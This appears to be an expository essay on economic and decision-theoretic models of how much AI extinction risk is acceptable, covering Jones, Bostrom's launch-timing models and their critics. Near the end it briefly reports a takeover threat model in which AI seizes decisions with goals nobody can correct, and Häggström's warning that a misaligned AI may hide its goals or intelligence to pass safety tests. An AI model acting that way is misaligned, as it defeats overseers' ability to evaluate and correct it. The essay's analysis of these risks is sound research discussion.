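In the launch table, human extinction is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers what follows if survival could be worse than extinction. He imagines a donor choosing between a charity that lowers the risk of extinction and one that works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Value is measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows how much each outcome counts for someone with r(p) = p^1.5.

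| Outcome | Value | Probability now | Weight after risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 6.7 million |

Each charity can change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. Lowering that probability makes the other three outcomes more likely in proportion to their present probabilities. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so to maximize expected utility the donor should clearly give to prevent extinction, and her gift has an expected value of about a billion happy years.

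Once the donor weights the outcomes for risk, the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, which is now worse overall, so the charity that hastens extinction ranks above doing nothing, and doing nothing ranks above preventing extinction. The person with this attitude is only moderately cautious. If she valued every bird species equally, she would choose a guarantee of seeing 36 new ones over a 50% chance of seeing 100.

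Pettigrew argues that the conclusion may also apply to donors who are not cautious themselves. He describes a climber leading seven others who must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because the choice could seriously harm the others. If most people affected by a donation are risk-averse, a donor should perhaps choose cautiously on their behalf.

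He does not recommend hastening extinction. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the premises, and he says he does not know which conclusion to draw.

The result depends on the probability Pettigrew gives to a long future of misery, and on his assumption that this future would be as bad as the best future would be good. If the miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, or were only a third as bad, the same cautious donor should try to prevent extinction. Nobody knows such a probability to within a factor of ten. The conclusion holds under many other changes. Pettigrew finds that it holds for any starting probability of extinction and, for someone with r(p) = p^1.6, even if the happy future is eight times better than he assumed.

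Pettigrew also assumes at first that the donor can change how likely humanity is to survive but not how well the survivors live. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a very cautious person might do better to reduce the later dangers directly. In Pettigrew's model, if both charities also spend money on making any future better, a small improvement is enough for the donor with r(p) = p^1.5 to prefer the charity that prevents extinction. More cautious donors need a much larger improvement. A worst-case argument for preventing extinction therefore needs a reason to think that the survivors will probably not live in misery, or that we can make a miserable future less likely.

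## How much catastrophe risk a gain can justify

In the running example, the gain of 10 and the loss of 1,000 are arbitrary. Economists have tried to derive both from how people trade money against the risk of death. Someone who wants a lot of money to accept a small chance of dying should also want a large gain from a technology that might kill everyone.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what chance of human extinction a planner choosing for society should accept in exchange for much faster growth. He summarises the answers in his 2025 slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. The planner accepts about a 33 percent chance if relative risk aversion (γ) is 1, but 2 percent or less if γ is 2 or 3. If AI would also halve the death rate, she accepts about 25 percent even when γ is 3.

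### What a year of life is worth

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, each year of life is worth $250,000, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of about $40,000. A year can be worth more than she spends in it because her last dollar buys much less happiness than her first. She values the whole year, including the food and shelter, but she pays for safety by giving up the things she needs least.

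Write c for consumption, with today's level as 1, and let death have a utility of zero. The utility of a year is then

- 6 + log c, if γ is 1
- 7 − 1/c, if γ is 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²), if γ is 3

The logarithm is natural, so it rises by about 0.69 each time consumption doubles. At today's consumption, all three formulas give 6 and assign the same value to a little extra consumption. They differ in the value they assign to great wealth.

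| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 | 6.49995 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now. Death is a finite loss on all three scales, so the planner does not have the unlimited willingness to pay that appears in Weitzman's theorem.

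### The cut-off

The working paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) contains two models. In the more realistic one, consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent a year with it, but AI has a one-time chance δ of killing everyone at the start. The planner discounts later years by 2 percent a year. Half of this accounts for the ordinary death rate of 1 percent, and the other half for impatience, net of births.

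Let B be the weighted average utility of a year without AI, and A the average with AI if everyone survives. She should use AI if (1 − δ) × A is greater than B, so the cut-off is

δ* = 1 − B/A = (A − B) / A

This is the break-even probability G / (G + L) from the launch table, where the gain G is A − B and the loss L is B. With a discount rate r and a growth rate g, the average utility of a year is 6 + g/r if γ is 1, and 7 − r/(r + g) if γ is 2.

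| γ | Average year without AI (B) | Average year with AI (A) | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 11 | 36% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.83 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 1.9% |

Jones gets 35 percent in the first row because he sets γ at 1.01. The figure of "2 percent or less" matches his 2023 calculation only when γ is 3, since a γ of 2 gives 4.9 percent. The cut-off falls steeply at both values because ordinary growth of 2 percent a year already takes a person most of the way to her maximum utility.

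If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the cut-off would rise only to 7.1 percent when γ is 2 and to 2.6 percent when it is 3. When γ is 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing.

The 33 percent comes from his simpler model. The planner runs the AI for T years, and each year adds 10 percent to consumption and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Without AI there is no growth at all. She chooses T to maximise

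e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

where u is the utility of a year and δ is now the yearly risk. One more year of AI costs her δ × u(c) and gains her g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of a little extra consumption. She should therefore stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is 6 today. The right side is 10/1, or 10. If γ is 1, the left side reaches 10 when log c has risen by 4, making people 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. If γ is 2, the left side reaches 10 when people are only 57 percent richer, so she stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

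The 33 percent is therefore sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the right side would be 5, which is below 6, and she would never switch the AI on. Jones describes both yearly risks as "completely made up".

Poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times her yearly consumption. She would run the AI for about five years at a yearly risk of 2 percent, while the average American would refuse. According to Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI’s Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), Jones does not offer any of his results as predictions or recommendations.

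The choice of γ still matters a great deal. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* puts people's measured γ at around 1.5 and notes that investors who bet as if it were 1 take very large risks. At 1.5, the one-time cut-off is about 10 percent. But nobody has ever had the incomes in these models, so applying γ to them is as much an extrapolation as applying it to near-zero consumption in Weitzman's theorem.

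### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200. The cut-off would then rise from 4.9 to 29 percent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent if γ is 3.

Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the future is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of life at today's value. When the death rate falls by half a point, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent and the future is worth 66.7 years. Even if AI made nobody richer, the planner would accept a risk of

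1 − 50/66.7 = 25 percent

Greater risk aversion cannot push the cut-off below this level, because γ affects only how she values consumption. Someone who cares only about her own survival would reason the same way, since either cancer or AI could kill her. Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also relies on weighing one risk of death against another.

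The result depends on very large medical gains. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the cut-off for a γ of 3 would be about 7 percent. If safer tools could bring the same cures, the longer lives would no longer count in favor of AI, and the cut-off would fall back to about 2 percent.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his planner does.

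### Growth that would happen anyway

In the simpler model, switching off the AI ends all economic growth, which makes the AI look better than it is. Tom Houlden corrects this in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) by letting consumption grow by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. With γ close to 1, 10 percent growth from AI and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the planner runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and her total risk falls from about 31 percent to about 14 percent. If she is more risk-averse, she never switches it on. Ordinary growth makes much less difference when AI brings 30 percent growth.

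Houlden also lets the planner pause to make the AI safer. In one example, six months of work cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. The pause helps only the less risk-averse planners. They intend to run the AI for a long time, so they benefit from the lower risk each year, while a cautious planner would soon switch it off anyway.

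Houlden's original table of ideal pauses had suggested that a pause is seldom worthwhile. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind it, which had settled on choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. His corrected code finds that some pause is best in cases the table had missed, so the table is no longer good evidence against pausing. (The error did not affect his results on growth or on the six-month pause.)

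### Paying to lower the risk

If someone is going to build advanced AI whatever the planner decides, she can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with one multiplication. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

per person. This is more than the average American's share of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

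Multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life still works fairly well when the risk is 1 percent. Suppose γ is 2 and there is no growth. Multiplication implies that a person would give up 6 percent of her consumption for the rest of her life to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate death, and the formula 7 − 1/c gives 5.7 percent. For a 10 percent chance, multiplication gives 60 percent and the formula gives 37.5 percent. Multiplication overstates how much consumption people would give up for large reductions in risk because each further cut in consumption hurts more.

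Jones compares AI with Covid-19. The pandemic threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by going out less and working less. A 1 percent risk from AI is about three times as large. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. Another difference is that people knew staying at home would reduce infections, while it is much less clear what a government should buy to prevent an AI catastrophe.

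His model therefore includes how well the spending works. If s is the share of GDP spent on safety, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones uses a more recent figure for consumption here. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.018, so the planner should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP a year.

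The effectiveness of spending depends on the amount spent, so Jones also solves a version that accounts for this. He assumes a 1 percent risk arriving in ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

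| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

The planner should spend nothing if the risk is only 0.1 percent, or if money is five times less effective than Jones first assumed. Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges, including risks from zero to 2 percent. Without counting future generations, the best amount to spend was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent.

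These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, because no one has measured how well the spending works. His case for a smaller sum is stronger. In his slides, he says $100 billion a year, about a third of a percent of US GDP, is easy to justify. If American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion in total, a year of that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that all Americans die by one in 34,000. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that the money would reduce the risk even that much, but she would need to base her argument on what the spending would achieve.

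### Catastrophes that arrive later

Jones assumes that people either die when the AI arrives or are safe from it for good. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider disasters that come later. They divide the future into four uncertain steps: someone builds AI that can do all economically valuable work (with probability p1), it takes over the important decisions (p2), its goals conflict with human welfare (p3), or its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when circumstances change (p4). The chance of extinction or permanent loss of control is

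p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every step has a probability of one half, the total is 12.5 + 6.25, or about 19 percent.

The AI might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal, such as a new drug. Growth under its management might slowly poison the environment. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

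In their main example, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, and a takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. She should then accept:

- an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent;
- certain extinction, but only if it comes at least 196 years later;
- a chance of at most 1.2 percent that the AI's goals cannot be corrected and everyone dies after 50 years, if there is also a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction;
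- no AI at all, if the yearly danger keeps growing as people get richer.

The limit of 0.28 percent is far stricter than Jones's figures, mainly because Growiec and Prettner's model values life today much more highly. They measure consumption as a multiple of the level at which living is no better than being dead, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. (This looks like an annual income in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar.) If γ is 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000.

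If we keep the same growth rates, discount rate and γ but value a year of life at six years of consumption, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. People's ordinary choices about safety support this lower value of life, so 0.28 percent is weak evidence about how much risk they would accept.

This problem matters less for their findings on how much consumption a planner would give up, because they use a γ of 1. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Valuing a year of life as Jones does lowers this only to 80 percent. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, people who give up 87.5 percent of their consumption are about seven years behind where they would have been.

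The planner would give up about 25 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. That loss puts people about one year behind. Growiec and Prettner associate this case with Yann LeCun's estimate of the danger, which they put below 0.01 percent. But the combined risk in the calculation is about 2 percent, because the calculation assumes that an AI takeover has already happened. Someone who shares LeCun's view thinks a takeover is very unlikely and would give up much less.

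They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has surely grown, but anyone who thinks the risk is around 1 percent and that money can reduce it will find their conclusion hard to avoid.

### When future people count

Jones cautiously adds future people to his spending model by counting one future generation, equal in size to the present population. This raises the best share of GDP to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, and the share of simulations that justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP from 65 to 84 percent.

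In deciding whether to build AI at all, future people can count on either side, because they would enjoy its benefits too. Suppose γ is 2 and AI would bring infinite wealth without lengthening lives. With a discount rate of r, the cut-off is

δ* = (1/7) × r / (r + 0.02)

| Discount rate | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0 | 0 |

A planner with a lower discount rate cares more about distant generations. Those generations would be rich even without AI, so they would gain little from it, but extinction would prevent them from existing.

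Longer lives reverse this effect. In one of Jones's examples, halving the death rate cuts the discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. The future becomes about eleven times as valuable, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 91 percent. Much of the added value comes from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. If the same number of people were born each year and lived twice as long, a planner who didn't discount the future would accept a risk of at most 50 percent. Counting future people therefore makes the planner more cautious only if AI would not greatly increase the number of life-years.

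A reader commenting on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that Jones leaves out the vast future that extinction would prevent, including digital people who could copy themselves. The objection is fair, but it does not clearly favour caution, because if AI is what makes such people possible, they count as part of the gain. Houlden shows that if AI makes the population grow by n percent a year, the yearly risk in the simpler model is in effect δ − n. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner should never switch the AI off. She would also accept a coin toss between extinction and slightly more than doubling the total welfare, and would keep accepting the same bet until everyone was dead. This looks like a good reason not to value extra people in exactly this way.

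The philosopher David Thorstad replies differently to people who give the long-term future enormous weight. They often think the risk of extinction is high, but if it stays high in later centuries, the future they hope to save is probably short.

Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth 1, and the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. If we survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

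1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/0.2 = 5

If the risk is 20 percent in every century, surviving this one is worth 5 centuries of value, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries. If the risk in later centuries were only 0.1 percent, surviving this one would be worth 1,000 centuries, and the same reduction would be worth 10 centuries, or 200 times as much. With a constant risk of R per century, removing all of this century's risk is worth R × 1/R = 1 century of value, whether R is 20 percent or 1 percent. A higher constant risk therefore does not make removing this century's risk more valuable.

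In the economic models, a constant risk of catastrophe from other causes works like a higher discount rate, as Houlden notes and as Growiec and Prettner also note. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 0.22 percent a year. If γ is 2, a planner who otherwise gives every future year equal weight would accept about a 1.4 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite wealth, whereas she would accept none without this background risk.

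Advocates of giving priority to the future usually answer that we live in a "time of perils", when the danger is high but will later fall. This could be true of AI if the danger comes mainly from building the first very powerful systems, but it is less likely if each new technology brings its own dangers. Powerful AI might make later centuries safer, for example by designing vaccines, but that would also be a reason to accept more risk in building it. Anyone who relies on a future of 10^23 people therefore needs evidence about risks in centuries that nobody can study yet.

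Thorstad's argument barely affects the case based on people now alive. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of dying in the next two decades is worth $100,000 to the average American, however long humanity would otherwise last.

### Models and acceptable risks

| Model | Main assumptions | Acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, yearly risk | γ = 1, growth of 10 percent, risk of 1 percent a year | 33% over 40 years |
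| The same | Risk of 2 percent a year | None |
| Houlden | γ near 1, risk of 1 percent a year, growth of 2 percent without AI | About 14% over 15 years |
| Jones, one-time risk | Growth of 10 percent; γ near 1, 2 or 3 | 35%, 4.9% or 1.9% |
| The same | γ = 3, AI halves the death rate | 26.5% |
| The same | γ = 2, infinite wealth | 7.1% |
| The same | γ = 2, infinite wealth, more weight on the future | 3.1% |
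| The same | γ = 2, infinite wealth, more weight on the future, AI halves the death rate | 91% |
| Growiec and Prettner | γ = 1.5, growth of 30 percent | 0.28% |
| The same | A year of life worth six years of consumption | About 16% |
| Jones, spending | AI arrives anyway with a 1 percent risk; money could remove half | 0.67%, after spending 15.8% of GDP a year |

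## Launching now or waiting to learn

Jones's one-time cut-offs apply to a planner who must build AI now or never. Pascal's reader could not put off her choice either, since delay counted as wagering against God. But people developing a technology can usually test it for a while before deciding.

### An open option

Suppose the technology in the running example has a 0.5 percent chance of being catastrophic. That is below the break-even probability of about 1 percent, so launching is better than never launching:

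0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 4.95

Suppose also that the developers can wait one period, and that anything they get a period later is worth 0.9 times as much. If the wait shows them whether the technology is safe, they will launch only if it is, and waiting is worth

0.9 × 0.995 × 10 ≈ 8.96

If the wait teaches them nothing, they face the same gamble later, which is worth 0.9 × 4.95 ≈ 4.46.

Waiting therefore gains them about 4 if they learn the truth and loses them about 0.5 if they learn nothing. Option value is what someone gains by keeping an irreversible choice open until she knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently that year. If a government might learn that a wild valley is more valuable than it now seems, it has a reason to delay flooding the valley for a dam, because it can still build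 the dam later but can't restore the valley once it is flooded. This reason applies even if the government is indifferent to risk.

The option to wait greatly lowers the acceptable risk. Never launching gives up the whole gain of 10, while waiting one period gives up only a tenth of it. If waiting reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, the developers should launch now only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Much less information can also justify the delay. At a risk of 0.5 percent, a test that never rejects a safe technology is worth waiting for if it catches more than 11 percent of dangerous ones.

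False alarms are more of a problem. If a test caught every dangerous technology but also failed half of the safe ones, waiting for it would be worth about 4.48, less than launching now. A test has no option value if the developers would launch whatever it showed.

### The operation

Delay does more harm if people are dying in the meantime. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligent AI to having a risky operation for a fatal disease. It takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose.

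World life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

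(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent

The cut-off is high because the promised lifespan is long. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If life also became twice as good, the cut-off would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching today with never launching, so it is a poor guide for anyone who can wait. At a risk of 90 percent, launching today gives a life expectancy of 140 years. If five years of research would cut the risk to 20 percent, waiting would raise life expectancy to almost 1,000 years, even after accounting for deaths before the launch.

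### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years. Launching a year later gives about 752 years, because the risk has fallen to 45 percent and about 97.5 percent of people are still alive to benefit. But once the risk has fallen to 20 percent, waiting another year adds less than one year of life expectancy.

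It follows from the model that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + s)

where s is the continuous rate at which research lowers the risk. For a fall of a tenth a year, s is 0.105 and the launch point is 19 percent, whatever the risk was at the start.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
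|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 15 months | 20 months | 23 months |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting brings little benefit. Long waits occur when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate.

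Damon Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021. As Bostrom summarises it, the best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard, the yearly risk people run while they wait. In the example, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent raises the chance of a safe launch from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional improvement of 2.5 percent, which only just matches the death rate.

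The table probably overstates the harm of short waits. A constant death rate of 2.5 percent gives people 40 more years on average, but it assumes the same death rate every year, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that death rate, with the risk falling by a tenth a year, the launch point is about 6 percent instead of 19. People who start at a risk of 20 percent should then wait for about 11 years instead of eight months.

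### Impatience and caution

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 percent a year for people who care less about later years. This greatly reduces the value of a 1,400-year lifespan. Under his assumptions, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years.

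The effect reverses if life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life soon. If that life is twice as good, the launch point with discounting is about 25 percent, so people facing a 20 percent risk should launch at once. Even an infinitely better life would raise the launch point only to 34 percent. Above that, people should wait for a safer launch, because their priority is to reach the new era alive.

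People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few would toss a coin between doubling the rest of their life and dying immediately. Bostrom represents this with a relative risk aversion (γ) over life-years of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. At that value, the coin toss is worth only 84 percent as much as the life a person already has, so they would refuse it. If we treat both lifespans as certain and apply no discounting, this level of risk aversion lowers the cut-off for launching now instead of never only from 97 to 93 percent.

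A γ of 0.26 describes fairly mild caution, and people have never had to choose between lifespans like these. If γ were 0.9, the same cut-off would be 30 percent. At 1 or above, immediate death would be infinitely bad on this scale, so nobody would accept any risk of it. Bostrom finds that substantial risk aversion does not radically change his results on timing, but the comparison with never launching depends heavily on how far γ can be applied beyond ordinary lifespans.

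### Pauses and tests

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone has a system powerful enough to launch, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope that what they learn carries over. Once the system exists, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress at that point, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out.

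Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, then falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for three months, by 25 percent over the next year, and by 5 percent a year after that. The risk is about 15 percent after three months and 11 percent after fifteen. Under the basic timing model, people should wait those fifteen months and then launch, because the risk is by then falling too slowly to justify further delay.

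In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. He also finds cases in which people should speed up the earlier work to reach the productive stage sooner, and sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system safely and on developers stopping once they have it.

A change in the death rate would also change the best launch date. If a new drug were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent, people could wait much longer, and Bostrom suggests that launching in 50 years might then make sense. If systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered plagues more likely, waiting would become more dangerous.

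Bostrom's last model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The decision-maker starts with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1 to 99 percent. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, and researchers run another test each time they cut the risk by a fifth. The average risk starts at 50 percent. Before counting any safety improvements, a single pass lowers it to about 20 percent and a single failure raises it to about 80 percent. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to results, such as launching after several passes and continuing to work after failures.

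The tests in this model help because dangerous systems usually fail them. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a superintelligent AI with goals its makers did not intend may hide those goals, or even how intelligent it is. If the most dangerous systems pass as often as the safe ones, developers learn nothing from a pass. They should then either find evidence that a system can't fake or give much less weight to its good behaviour.

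### Who counts

All these results leave out people who do not yet exist. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the reason not to wait is the risk of extinction from causes other than AI, rather than deaths from old age. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, Binder's rule is to launch when the risk from AI falls to about 0.9 percent. If the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that means waiting 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table.

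Even a modest concern for later generations justifies a longer wait. One critic rebuilt the model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people now alive do best to launch after about 9 years, at a risk of 32 percent. With the sacrifice, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent.

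Häggström finds the person-affecting assumption especially odd coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found the movement to protect the very long-term future. He calls the paper's statement of the assumption a deniability clause, because if readers find the advice reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only calculating what one view implies. Häggström fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally.

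Bostrom told other critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also said that governments care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, and the paper says that the calculation's results alone do not support any particular policy. But the comparison with surgery is much easier to remember than the assumption behind it, and most people who think human extinction would be a tragedy have reasons beyond their own deaths.

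Living people also care about things other than their own lifespans. Bostrom thinks their concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake while her grandchildren may want to hurry for hers. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, so his guess is weak evidence, but Bostrom's models do not measure such preferences either.

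Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient decides about her own operation, but launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who would refuse. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgical comparison strengthens his objection, because a surgeon who expected an operation to lengthen a patient's life would still have to get her consent.

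The best time to launch differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and are more likely to die during a delay. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. The advice could reverse if people gain little from living beyond about 70, because the old would then have little to gain and the young would have a normal lifespan to lose. Bostrom rejects that premise, citing a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

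The critic who rebuilt the model also discussed Bostrom's remark that the risk in his models could equally represent the share of people who die at the launch. On the simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The critic argued that almost everyone would find the killing horrible, and that the gamble is worse because it may leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy and leaves out how fairly the years are shared. He also thought that killing people in a lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technological progress is not. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that a rise in life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

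Someone who runs the model a year later starts from a lower risk, while the launch point stays the same. It was therefore a mistake to object that the model would advise the same delay every time and so postpone the launch forever. Bostrom describes a more realistic way the launch could be postponed forever. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, they can always expect to survive the wait, and each new group may put off the launch again.

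Critics also pointed out that the models leave out some important outcomes. Superintelligence might bring something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it, or medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow. His main tables give no probability to either outcome, so they are more useful for showing how one assumption affects another than for choosing a launch date.

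He also lists ways an attempt to pause could backfire even if an ideal pause would help. Development might move into secret military projects or to rivals who do not wait. The body that enforces the pause might become oppressive. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive when it ends.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

For economists, the choice between launching now and waiting depends largely on how people would learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the evidence arrives with time. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how productive it has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

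Each year without a disaster makes a later one less likely. In one example, the chance of a disaster ever happening starts at 20 percent, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Society should therefore start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up once it is fairly sure that the technology is safe.

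Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth makes the technology more valuable, but the damage grows with the technology, and in some sectors it would never end. At a discount rate of 4 percent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the first year's damage. At 3.8 percent growth, it is 500 times, while a year's delay still forgoes only a year of benefits.

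The result holds only from some date onwards, because faster growth also makes the new technology overtake the old one sooner. It also depends on the damage growing in step with productivity, which is plausible for a technology that criminals can misuse, since a more capable tool lets them do more harm. Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that governments could keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

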